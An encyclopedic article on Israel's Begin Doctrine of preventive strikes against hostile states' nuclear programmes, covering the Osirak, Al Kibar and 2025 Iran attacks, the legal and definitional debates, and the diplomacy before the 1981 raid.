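# The Begin Doctrine: Israel's policy of stopping hostile states in its region from getting nuclear weapons by force

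## What the Begin Doctrine is and the nuclear facts behind it

The Begin Doctrine is Israel's policy of using force to keep hostile states in its region from developing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared it in June 1981, after Israeli aircraft had destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and said that every later Israeli government would act the same way. Israel has since counted three air attacks under it:

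- **7 June 1981, Iraq:** Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad.
- **6 September 2007, Syria:** Al Kibar, a reactor near Deir ez-Zor that North Korea had helped to build in secret. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018.
- **From 13 June 2025, Iran:** uranium enrichment plants and other sites, in a conflict that resumed in 2026.

Amos Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the Syrian raid. In *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 essay for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, he writes that the policy applies only to countries that are hostile to Israel and call for its destruction. The main dispute about the policy is whether a standing threat of attack discourages governments from seeking a bomb or pushes them to hide the work. Much of the answer depends on how states make bomb material and how much of that work outsiders can see.

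### Prevention and pre-emption

Newspapers and officials often call these attacks pre-emptive, as does Yadlin's essay. International relations scholars use the term more strictly, and by their definitions the attacks are preventive.

A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is 5 June 1967, when Israel opened the Six-Day War by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian divisions were massed in Sinai. A preventive strike comes earlier, against a danger that the state expects to grow. Israel's June 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a clear case. Iraq had no bomb and no working reactor of Osirak's size, it shared no border with Israel, and its army was fighting Iran. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) also classes the June 2025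 attack on Iran as preventive, because Israel struck while Iran was the weaker side, without waiting for it to acquire a nuclear weapon.

An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, argues that pre-emptive and preventive strikes differ less in moral principle than in how strong the evidence is that the enemy is bound to attack. Troops moving up to a border are some evidence of a coming attack, but a half-built reactor is much weaker evidence of what its owner will do in five years. Even mobilisation is seldom conclusive, which is why pre-emption is so rare. The essay cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War. Whether the Six-Day War belongs on that list is open to argument. *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*, an article in The Middle East Journal,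 questions what criteria would distinguish it from a surprise attack or a preventive strike.

The Begin Doctrine is preventive because its trigger is the development of a weapon, not preparation to use one. Yadlin describes the dilemma this creates for a prime minister. An attack is feasible early in a programme, but few foreign governments would accept it as legitimate then. By the time they would, the reactor may already be running, which would make it too late to bomb.

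### Two routes to bomb material

The core of a nuclear weapon is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing that material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb.

Reactors produce plutonium from uranium-238, which makes up most natural uranium. The fuel in a running reactor gives off neutrons, and uranium-238 atoms that absorb one soon turn into plutonium-239. Technicians then take out the irradiated material, dissolve it behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically. Iraq's first request to France, in late 1974, was for a gas-graphite reactor, the type that had made plutonium for France's own bombs. According to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, France refused and offered a copy of Osiris, a research reactor near Paris with an output of 40 megawatts that engineers could raise to 70. It would yield less plutonium, but its strong flow of neutrons could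 still irradiate natural uranium, and the deal included a "hot lab" suited to separating the plutonium. The reactor's fuel was also a worry because it contained about 13 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade.

A project like this is hard to hide. The Osirak building was about 100 metres long, and Israeli analysts had images of the earthworks by mid-1977, four years before the raid. They could identify the reactor's position because the builders had dug straight down there. Such a project is also a single target, so one successful raid can undo years of construction.

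Once a reactor has started up and run for a while, it is "hot", meaning that it holds intensely radioactive fission products. A bomb that breaks it open can then spread them over the surrounding country. The Israeli government gave this reason for its timing in a statement of June 1981, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*. It said its sources had named early July or early September 1981 for the start-up, after which no Israeli government could contemplate bombing the reactor. Al Kibar had no fuel in it either when Israel struck, according to *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a comparison of the three attacks by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute.

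Yadlin writes that an attack is possible only before a reactor is hot, which is slightly overstated. Aircraft can wreck a hot reactor as easily as a cold one, but doing so causes more harm to people downwind and therefore has worse consequences for the attacking government. Start-up is thus effectively a deadline for an attack, and both sides know in advance that it is approaching.

Enrichment has no such deadline. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges spin a gaseous uranium compound very fast, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. A plant passes the gas through a long series of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The early steps take most of the work. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 7, it has to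 remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5%, a typical level for power-station fuel. Getting from 3.5% to 20% means removing another 165, from 20% to 60% another 23, and from 60% to 90% only 4 more.

Enriched uranium is far less radioactive than used reactor fuel, so bombing a working enrichment plant does not cause the kind of fallout that bombing a hot reactor would. The difficulty is in finding all the plants, reaching them and keeping them out of action. Yadlin argues that a government can disperse, conceal and protect centrifuges much better than a reactor. Workshops can also make new centrifuges, and a truck can carry away uranium that is already enriched. The BESA Center concedes that Israeli intelligence completely missed Libya's centrifuge programme, which the United States and Britain ended in 2003. Its comparison lists the Iraqi and Syrian reactors as destroyed, but describes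 the result in Iran as severe damage short of complete elimination.

### What the treaty requires, and what it permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits its nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it. In return, members may buy and build civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not ban reactors or enrichment, and a member may withdraw on three months' notice.

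Iraq was a member, and The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) notes that this obliged it to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, written for the Arms Control Association by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, lists further safeguards at Osirak: regular inspections, automatic cameras around the core, lead seals on the fuel rods, and French personnel managing the reactor through 1989. France also promised to withhold fresh fuel if it found evidence of misuse. To divert used fuel, Iraq would have had to time a shutdown to suit plutonium production, rearrange the core to hide the missing rods and falsify the operating records, all with French staff present. The CIA concluded in 1983 that it would also have been difficult to breed plutonium in a blanket of uranium around the core without detection.

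Begin did not accept that inspection was enough, and he had some grounds for doubt. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2004), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, recounts that in 1980 the American Secretary of State, Edmund Muskie, told Israel's foreign minister that international bodies had difficulty supervising nuclear activity effectively. Safeguards are strongest at a declared site with foreigners on the premises, such as Osirak. They are much weaker where a government declares nothing, as in Syria, which was building Al Kibar without telling the IAEA.

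A state can also come very close to a bomb without building one. A threshold state has the material, or the means to make it quickly, and enough of the other skills to assemble a weapon soon after deciding to. Iran before June 2025 is the usual example. It had stockpiled uranium enriched to about 60%, which left only 4 atoms to remove in the count above, and Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* describes it as reportedly one decision away from building weapons. A policy of stopping "development" has to define which step toward that position is forbidden.

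### Israel's own arsenal

Israel itself has never joined the NPT, and IAEA safeguards do not cover its main nuclear site, near Dimona in the Negev desert. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, count Israel among the world's nine nuclear-armed states. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reported an estimate of about 90 warheads in November 2026. Older figures were much higher. *Strategic Doctrine*, a page that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) last updated in 2000, gives a figure of several hundred.

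The government's standard line is that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The historian Avner Cohen calls the resulting position "nuclear opacity", in which everyone believes the weapons exist and Israel avoids the diplomatic consequences of admitting it. Pressure on this position was growing in Washington by late 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*.

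Israel's nuclear arsenal began with a French reactor. By the mid-1950s, David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wanted a nuclear capability because Israel's Arab neighbours would always outnumber it, the Center for Israel Education explains. The United States offered a small research reactor that gave no path to a weapon, so Israel turned to France. The stated purpose of their official 1957 agreement was peaceful power generation, but an unwritten project served both countries' weapons plans. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) opens with American diplomats in an Israeli helicopter noticing a large building site in the Negev early in 1960. When Israeli leaders looked at Iraq's Osirak reactor in the 1970s, they knew from their own experience that a French reactor described as peaceful could serve a weapons programme.

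Geography is part of the reason Israel does not simply rely on its own nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear-armed neighbour. Israel is smaller than New Jersey, and FAS estimates that a hostile fighter could cross it from the Jordan to the Mediterranean in under four minutes. A handful of nuclear bombs could destroy most of the country. According to the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, cited by Ford, Israel's leaders thought that this vulnerability and the character of the Arab regimes, above all Saddam Hussein's, made a stable balance of the American–Soviet kind unlikely in the Middle East.

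Jean-Pierre Chauvet, the French ambassador to Israel, argued the opposite in July 1980. He said Jews and Arabs lived so intermingled that an Iraqi nuclear bomb used on Israel could kill many thousands of Arabs, and that it would be lunacy for Iraq to acquire one. That would give a cautious ruler a reason not to use a bomb, but Israeli ministers doubted that Saddam was cautious, and Israeli governments have been unwilling to take the risk.

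### Before 1981

Israel was attacking other states' weapons programmes long before Begin stated the policy. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired a rocket and then paraded two new types through Cairo. German engineers who had worked on the Nazi rocket programme were developing them at a military site called Factory 333. That August, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, obtained a document that put the number of rockets under construction at 900. Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked on the project, told the Israelis that Egypt was trying to arm the rockets with radioactive waste.

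Mossad targeted the scientists in a campaign named Operation Damocles. Heinz Krug, who ran a supply company in Munich, disappeared in September 1962. That November, a parcel bomb injured the secretary of the engineer Wolfgang Pilz in Cairo, and another killed five Egyptian workers at a rocket factory. Agents also threatened the scientists' families. Swiss police arrested two of the agents, including Joklik, who was now working for Mossad. The scandal endangered Israel's improving relations with West Germany, and in March 1963 Ben-Gurion demanded the resignation of Mossad's chief, Isser Harel.

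The threats, together with diplomatic pressure, drove the scientists out of Egypt by the end of 1963, and by 1967 the rocket programme had come to a standstill. The campaign was only a partial success, because Egypt then got Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. Harel's successor, Meir Amit, thought that Harel had overestimated the danger. Yitzhak Shamir, who led the Mossad unit behind the attacks, argued with the French government about Osirak as foreign minister in 1980. In the early 1960s Begin, then in opposition, was among those who accused Ben-Gurion of being soft on the Germans.

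Israel's effort against Iraq began with diplomacy under Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, whose Labor government held office from 1974 to 1977. According to Ford's chronology, Foreign Minister Yigal Allon took Israel's objections to Paris on 29 and 30 April 1975, while France and Iraq were still completing their draft agreement. His hosts assured him that France, which had not signed the NPT, would behave as though it had. In October Rabin asked US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to obstruct the deal, and Kissinger said he had tried without success. When Allon approached Iran in February 1977, a senior Iranian official already knew about the reactor but would not help raise the alarm, for fear of drawing attention to Iran's plans to do the same thing.

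The only secret work disclosed from the Rabin years is espionage. Israel Defense reports that from early 1977, military intelligence and its eavesdropping branch, Unit 8200, compiled key words to pick relevant telegrams out of international traffic, and later replaced many of them with the telex numbers of the companies involved. Nahum Admoni, then Mossad's deputy head, led a joint group called "New Era" that aimed to stop the reactor.

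The first covert attack in Ford's chronology came on 6 April 1979, when Begin was in power. Explosives went off at the plant on the French Mediterranean coast where the finished reactor core was awaiting shipment. An unknown environmental group claimed responsibility, but European authorities blamed Mossad. Ramberg judges that losing the core would have set the reactor back by years, but the explosion only damaged it, and France and Iraq agreed on a prompt repair.

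## What Israel declared in 1981 and where it has drawn the line since

The Israeli government told the public about the Osirak raid on 8 June 1981, almost a day after it happened. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, sent the Security Council an English text of the announcement the same day. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) is the closest thing the Begin Doctrine has to an official version. Nearly all of it concerns one reactor. The government states the general policy only at the end, where it says it would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people" and would defend its citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal".

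The rest of the announcement mostly concerns Iraq's intentions. The government said it had learned from sources it considered beyond doubt that the reactor, "despite its camouflage", was designed to produce atomic bombs. It also claimed that after Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the site in September 1980, Saddam Hussein had remarked that Iran had attacked in vain, because Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone.

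Begin made the same case at a press conference in Tel Aviv on 9 June. According to Time's *Attack*, he read out what he said was a Baghdad newspaper's assurance to Iranians that the reactor was meant for "the Zionist enemy", and he predicted that Iraq would soon be able to make three to five 20-kiloton bombs. He also repeated the general pledge, this time against "any enemy". When a reporter asked how Israel would react if Libya got the bomb, Begin replied, to laughter, that he would deal with one lunatic first and leave the other, Muammar Gaddafi, for "another time".

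The newspaper quotation turned out to be false. In a letter of 19 June from 10 Downing Street (1981), the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told two correspondents that the paper, *Al-Jumhuriyah*, had printed no such sentence, and that people in Israel now acknowledged this. The real editorial did call the reactor a grave danger to Israel, but it attributed that view to Begin and "the Zionist circles". Saddam did not appear to have made the remark attributed to him in the 8 June announcement either. The two quotations had been the most direct public evidence that the reactor was "against our people", though Thatcher did not doubt Iraq's potential hostility.

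On 15 June Begin extended the pledge to his successors. He told the American network CBS, in an interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that the raid would be a precedent and that "every future Israeli prime minister will act, in similar circumstances, in the same way". The words "in similar circumstances" leave a successor a good deal of room to decide whether to act, since no two nuclear programmes are alike.

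Two of his ministers restated the policy in different terms that October. On 1 October, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir defended the raid before the UN General Assembly and, in the same speech, supported a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East (Shamir 1981, *Address to the United Nations General Assembly by Foreign Minister Shamir*). Later that month, Defence Minister Ariel Sharon told visiting Jewish leaders that Israel would never tolerate an Arab state making or possessing nuclear weapons, Syria invading southern Lebanon, or Iraq stationing troops in Syria, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Sharon Lists Developments Israel Would Not Tolerate* (1981). He also said Israel would not accept even a small breach of the peace treaty with Egypt.

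The conventional items on Sharon's list are easy to check, because an army crossing a border is visible within hours. The nuclear item is much harder to check. It also refers to an Arab state manufacturing or possessing nuclear weapons, whereas Begin spoke of an enemy developing them. Taken literally, Sharon's wording would have required Israel to wait longer before striking Iraq, and it would not have covered Iran, which is not Arab.

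### Who is an "enemy"?

The 1981 announcement does not define which states count as hostile. One possible test is whether a legal state of war exists. The Israeli government argued that it was already in a state of war with Iraq, which Thatcher's correspondents dated to 1948. That test would also cover Syria, but it fits Iran poorly. Another test is what a government declares about Israel. Yadlin's INSS essay limits the doctrine to hostile countries that call for Israel's destruction. This would explain why Israel has left Pakistan alone, although Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has never recognised Israel. Sharon's phrase "Arab state" suggests a third test, which would cover Egypt even though Israel was at peace with it.

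Whichever test Israel uses, a country's status can change in less time than it takes to build a reactor. Iran was a friendly monarchy in 1977, when Israel sought its help against Osirak. Two years later, a revolution brought to power a government that Israel considers its most dangerous enemy. An Israeli planner applying the doctrine therefore has to judge what kind of government a country has now and what kind it may have by the time its nuclear plants are running.

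### What does "develop" mean?

The word could refer to owning a reactor, enriching uranium or building the weapon itself. The choice would determine whether it covers, for example, an ordinary nuclear power station whose owner accepts IAEA safeguards, or a secret laboratory where engineers test explosives and design a bomb but have no nuclear material yet.

| Meaning of "develop" | Power reactor under safeguards | Secret weapons laboratory | What Israel would have to know |
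|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a reactor | Attack, preferably before start-up | No attack | That the reactor exists |
| Enriching uranium | Attack only if the state enriches its own fuel | No attack until the state starts enriching | Where the centrifuges are, and to what level they enrich |
| Building a weapon | No attack | Attack at once | What engineers are doing inside an undeclared building |

A rule against reactors would be the easiest to enforce but the hardest to defend, because it would require Israel to bomb power stations that the NPT expressly allows while ignoring people who were designing a bomb. A rule against building weapons is closest to the ordinary meaning of Begin's sentence, but it depends on intelligence that a state may never get. A weapons laboratory can look like any other workshop, and by the time Israel was sure of its purpose, the bomb material might already exist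 somewhere else.

Osirak was a declared reactor under safeguards, so it resembled the power station more than the laboratory. Begin seems to have felt the weakness of that position, because he soon claimed that the raid had also destroyed a site of the other kind. The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin says raid destroyed secret installation, too* reports that he described a secret installation 40 yards below ground, built to escape the IAEA's notice. A week after the raid, Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981) put it only 13 feet down and said it was allegedly for separating plutonium. If such a plant had existed, Israel could have justified the raid under almost any meaning of "develop".

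The American government was more guarded. Acting Secretary of State Walter Stoessel told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the reactor could give Iraq the capability to build atomic weapons "if other elements were added", which is true of many reactors (*The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981).

Israel has not drawn the line at the same point each time. It bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before either had started up, which fits the strictest rule in the table. But Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades when Israel bombed its plants in June 2025.

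### Which weapons count, and who decides?

Israel has mostly applied the doctrine to nuclear weapons, although "weapons of mass destruction" normally includes chemical and biological ones too. Syria had a chemical arsenal in 2007, as Yadlin notes, but the Israeli raid that September targeted the reactor. When Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu described the policy as preventing enemies "from arming themselves with nuclear weapons". He also credited Israel with stopping Syria from "developing nuclear capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*. Developing that capability is a different threshold from acquiring weapons.

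More recently, the list has grown to include ballistic missiles. At the end of the June 2025 fighting, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed two existential threats: nuclear weapons and 20,000 ballistic missiles. Missiles with conventional warheads are not usually considered weapons of mass destruction. If they can justify a preventive strike by themselves, a state that gave up all its nuclear work could still be a target.

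Israel has always insisted on deciding for itself whether a state has crossed the line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's raid* explained the June 1981 attack mainly by this refusal to trust anyone else. Drawing partly on interviews with Israeli scientists, the newspaper judged that the safeguards would almost certainly have exposed any military use in time. The Israelis replied that nobody could guarantee that foreign pressure would then stop Iraq. This argument has merit, since safeguards can detect a violation but cannot stop one.

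Stoessel told the senators that Israel had neither consulted nor informed the United States, and that in the American view Israel still had diplomatic options. In his December 1981 statement to the American ambassador (Begin 1981, *Text of Begin's Statement*), Begin still maintained that there had been "no doubt" about the bomb. He declined to name the source of the final information, so outsiders could not test the evidence that had prompted the attack.

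In Israel, the decision to use force belongs to the government in office, even one that has lost its majority. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu can still take Israel to war*, written after the October 2026 election, explains that Israeli law does not bar a caretaker government from starting a war. Doing so does raise the questions of how ministers must make the decision and whether the danger is too urgent to leave to their successors.

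### Is it a doctrine at all?

The Begin Doctrine consists of an announcement, a press conference and a television interview, whereas a military doctrine is usually a written document that tells commanders what to plan for. Yadlin, who helped carry it out, calls it "unofficial". No Israeli law requires a prime minister to follow it, and Begin had no power to bind his successors.

Not all Israeli politicians supported Begin at the time. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff and then an opposition Labor politician, said he had information that the reactor was further from completion than Begin suggested, and that the raid could have waited until after the 30 June election. He also said Begin's jokes at the press conference were so light-hearted that they damaged the government's credibility, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. Gur objected to the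 raid's timing and Begin's tone, but he did not argue that Israel should have let Iraq finish the reactor and start it up.

The pledge has nonetheless put some pressure on Israeli leaders. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a public threat and failing to carry it out. Begin's statement created an audience cost for his successors as well as himself, because any later prime minister who allowed a hostile neighbour to get a nuclear bomb would have to explain why the circumstances were not "similar".

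Each strike made the policy politically harder to abandon. The 2007 raid took place under Ehud Olmert, who led a different party from Begin's, so the policy could no longer be seen as Begin's personal conviction. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, so the Israeli public could not hold leaders to it as an official precedent before then, but foreign governments knew of it much earlier. By 2025 Begin's pledge had become a standard for judging prime ministers. Some commentators wrote that Netanyahu had passed "the Begin test with distinction" by attacking Iran. Shahin Berenji, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that verdict premature because Iran could still rebuild its nuclear program.

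The doctrine does not make an attack automatic. Yadlin recalls that ministers and officers disagreed during long deliberations before both the 1981 and the 2007 decisions, and he doubts that the two successes prove the doctrine will always be workable. Because nobody has defined "develop", a prime minister who prefers to wait can also say that the enemy has not crossed the line yet. This vagueness is a problem for deterrence, though, because a rival who wants to avoid an attack cannot tell exactly what not to do.

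### Capability or intent

The dispute over "develop" reflects a larger one about whether Israel should attack based on a state's ability to build nuclear weapons or on whether it appears to want them.

Writing for The Jerusalem Post in June 2026, Shimon Refaeli argues in *Operation Rising Lion, one year ago, marks a shift in Israel's thinking* that Israel should judge its enemies by their capability rather than their intentions. Intentions can change overnight, he reasons, when a leader falls or politics shifts, while missiles and nuclear plants remain. Israelis spent years debating whether Iran's rulers were rational and meant their threats, which he considers the wrong questions. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence judged that Egypt and Syria did not want war. Before the massacre of 7 October 2023, officials told the public that Israel had deterred Hamas. In both cases the enemy had the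 means to attack and used them.

Those two cases show how badly a government can misread an opponent, but Refaeli picked them because an attack followed, so they can't show how often states with dangerous weapons leave them unused. His example from May 1967 even supports the opposite conclusion. He lists Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran, its expulsion of UN forces and the massing of Arab armies in Sinai as military capabilities, but they alarmed Israel because they were signs of what Egypt was about to do.

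The main objection to a capability trigger is that almost any advanced civilian programme would qualify. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have plants that enrich uranium for power stations, and enriching it to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Thatcher raised a similar problem in her 1981 letter, writing that her correspondents' argument would logically justify an unprovoked Iraqi attack on an Israeli reactor.

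Calling a state an enemy requires a judgement about its intentions. Defenders of the doctrine therefore rely on such a judgement if they answer that it applies only to enemies, and not to countries like the Netherlands. Refaeli himself writes of Iran's "military nuclear infrastructure", though whether it was military was a large part of the dispute. In practice Israel uses both tests, watching the countries it considers hostile and deciding when to attack them by their capability.

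The balance between capability and intent has also shifted. In 1981 the evidence of capability was thin. Thatcher did not believe that Iraq could make bomb material, or that it could have learned to do so undetected. Begin relied heavily on Saddam's supposed aims. By 2025 Iran had uranium enriched to about 60%, and the case for force could be made without settling what its leaders wanted. Refaeli presents Begin as an early follower of the capability principle, which is hard to reconcile with how Begin defended the raid.

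Under a capability trigger, a government that Israel considers hostile cannot make itself safe by keeping its nuclear programme peaceful, because Israel objects to the peaceful plants themselves. The government would have to give up the technology or stop being Israel's enemy. That makes it much harder for Israel to offer assurance, the promise to leave a complying state alone.

### The lines on Iran in 2026

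Israeli officials set at least four different red lines for Iran during 2026. They have rarely defined a red line with a number, apart from Netanyahu's attempt at the UN in 2012 to set one at a particular stage of uranium enrichment.

Netanyahu most often draws the line at an Iranian nuclear weapon. In June, after the United States and Iran had reached a deal, he declared that Iran would not have one "with or without an agreement" (i24NEWS, *With or without an agreement, Iran will not have a nuclear weapon*, 2026). Unlike Begin, who had claimed to speak for every future prime minister, he limited his promise at the Western Wall on 10 September to his own time in office: "As long as I am prime minister, Iran will not have nuclear weapons."

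He added that President Trump had just announced that Iran was trying to arm itself again. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu says Iran will not be allowed nuclear weapon* pointed out that Trump had made a weaker claim, that the United States had "noticed there's a little activity at Pickaxe", a tunnel complex near the enrichment site at Natanz. Drawing the line at a weapon leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because outsiders seldom see one and have to infer it from indirect evidence such as trucks and tunnels.

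In July, Israel's Channel 12 reported that the security establishment had drawn up a list of red lines for Netanyahu to take to Trump. Officials described the most important one, the removal of all enriched uranium from Iran, as non-negotiable, according to The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL'S RED LINES*. This demand is much more specific than the pledge about weapons, and inspectors could verify much of it. A red line is normally a warning to a rival not to take a further step, but Iran already had the uranium and would have to give it up to comply.

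Other statements that summer made force depend on Iran's behaviour, particularly an attack on Israel. *Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first* (Michael and Shalom, 2026) collects several. Defence Minister Israel Katz said that war could resume if the United States decided to act and Israel joined in, or if Iran fired at Israel. He also said Israel would act on clear intelligence about Iranian intentions, the kind of trigger Refaeli rejects. Netanyahu promised to answer any attack with greater force, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army was ready to resume fighting at once against anyone who harmed Israel.

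The two authors dislike this wording. They acknowledge that Katz also told the army to prepare for an independent operation, and that ministers may be bolder in private. But they argue that if the public hears only about retaliation, it will come to see an Iranian attack as a precondition for an Israeli one. They also object to rigid thresholds in general, because an enemy who knows the threshold can build up its forces to just below it. This is a real drawback of precise red lines, although an enemy can't be sure how to comply with a vague one.

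Israel's broadest red line concerns the Iranian regime itself more than its nuclear program. When Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, Netanyahu (2026), in *Statement by Prime Minister Netanyahu*, described the aim as removing "the existential threat posed by the terrorist regime". He also expressed hope that Iranians would take their fate into their own hands, according to the transcript in PBS's *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). By November he was calling the regime's overthrow the only permanent solution. An Iranian government cannot satisfy that demand by changing its nuclear policy, so the demand gives Tehran no reason to restrain its nuclear program.

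Officials have sometimes threatened force without naming a line. In September an unnamed Israeli official told the Saudi-owned channel Al Hadath that Israel would strike again, with or without American participation, if Tehran crossed "any of the red lines". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel reportedly plans strike on Iran as regime rebuilds nuclear program* does not list them.

After the October election, President Isaac Herzog asked Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's rival, to form a government. Eisenkot announced a minority government in early December, and his party described him as open to attacking Iran, according to Euronews' *Israel's Gadi Eisenkot looks to broaden coalition after announcing minority government* (2026). That fits Or Horvitz's forecast in The Jerusalem Post's *How a new Israeli government could reshape the country's foreign policy* that a successor would keep the same basic posture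 towards Iran. Horvitz also expected Israel to coordinate closely with Washington on any military action, which would give the United States more influence over the decision than Begin allowed in 1981.

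## From warning to air strike: Iraq, 1980–1981

The United States had little say over the 1981 raid on Osirak, although it had almost eleven months' warning, much of it from Samuel Lewis, its ambassador to Israel. Two days after the attack, Lewis cabled the new secretary of state, Alexander Haig, because he feared that the change from President Carter to President Reagan in January had left "a gap in our institutional memory". In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, Lewis (1981) retraced his secret talks with Begin. He did not defend the timing of the raid, but wrote that the talks had left him in no doubt that Israel would destroy the reactor before it started up.

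### Begin's appeal to Carter

In the summer of 1980 the Israeli and foreign press ran many stories about Iraq's nuclear programme, partly because of Israel's own efforts. According to Ford's chronology, ministers called on 7 July for a publicity campaign aimed mainly at France. Begin spent about ten days in hospital early that month, and on 17 July he asked Lewis to visit him at home, where he talked only about Iraq. He gave Lewis an emotional message asking Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was "too late". Lewis passed it on and added his own forecast that unless Washington could change French policy and reassure Israel, it should expect Israel to act alone within about six months, perhaps even with a conventional air strike.

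The reply took five weeks. In the meantime American officials talked privately with the French. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions*, describes the State Department's record of a 25 July meeting at which a senior French official told them that France was pre-irradiating the enriched uranium. This meant running it in a reactor before shipping it, so that it became dangerously radioactive to handle. The official said this made it unusable in a weapon, and he insisted on absolute secrecy because the Iraqis did not know. France therefore could not use this publicly to answer Begin's fears. It was only a partial answer anyway, because irradiated fuel would not have stopped Iraq from breeding plutonium once the reactor was running.

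Lewis delivered the American reply on 22 August, but it did not reassure Begin, who said he was "most suspicious of French motives" and that Israel did not intend to rely on promises. Lewis promised strong diplomatic efforts in Paris and Rome and a detailed exchange of intelligence. Over the next few weeks Begin asked several times for news, and Lewis could only stall.

Lewis came to believe that Israel nearly attacked that September. On the 29th his embassy reported hints that Israel was tempted to use the new war between Iran and Iraq as cover. Iranian jets attacked the reactor site the next day, and the French and Italian technicians fled and stayed away for several months. Lewis thought Israel then shelved its plan because the reactor could not start without the technicians. He gave no direct evidence for this, and Begin's ministers had not yet approved a raid.

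### Pressure on Iraq's suppliers

Israel had no diplomatic contact with Iraq, so it tried to persuade the countries supplying the reactor. Since 1977 it had been asking France to replace the weapons-grade fuel with a new type called Caramel, which contained too little uranium-235 for a bomb. French ministers answered that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had not agreed to it. France also had commercial reasons not to offend Baghdad. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), it wanted a secure supply of Iraqi oil after the embargo of 1973–1974 and hoped to sell Iraq weapons.

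Ford lists Israel's next diplomatic attempts. In July 1980 Foreign Minister Shamir sent a handwritten letter to his Italian counterpart, Emilio Colombo, whose country was supplying laboratories in which Iraq could separate plutonium. In September Israel's ambassador in Bonn asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to intercede with the French. Schmidt thought it over and refused, saying that France's promises "must suffice". Shamir raised the matter with the French foreign minister that month and again in November, when he also saw President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. The French told him nothing new. In January 1981 Giscard advised the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, that Israel's best protection was a military pact with the United States. Peres replied that Israel did not want to be anyone's protectorate.

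American pressure achieved no more. Carter had weakened it in July by saying publicly that the United States would not impose its views about the Middle East on nuclear states such as France.

Israeli officials also hinted at force in public. On 15 July the director general of Begin's office told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that Israel could not sit idle until an Iraqi bomb fell on it. Iraq took notice, and ten days later its ambassador in Paris accused Israel of planning to strike the reactor. Israel meant these hints mainly for Paris and Washington, and none of them offered Iraq a way to keep its reactor and avoid an attack.

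### The dispute among ministers

Begin convened his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. Ramberg's account for the Arms Control Association describes an intense debate in which Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, the military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy and others doubted both that Iraq could build a bomb and that a strike would work. They also predicted serious political damage inside and outside the Arab world. Israel's peace treaty with Egypt was nineteen months old. Time reported that Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer feared for relations with the United States. Military intelligence warned ministers in a paper that Washington might respond with an arms embargo, according to Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can’t fly solo in Israel to attack Iran*.

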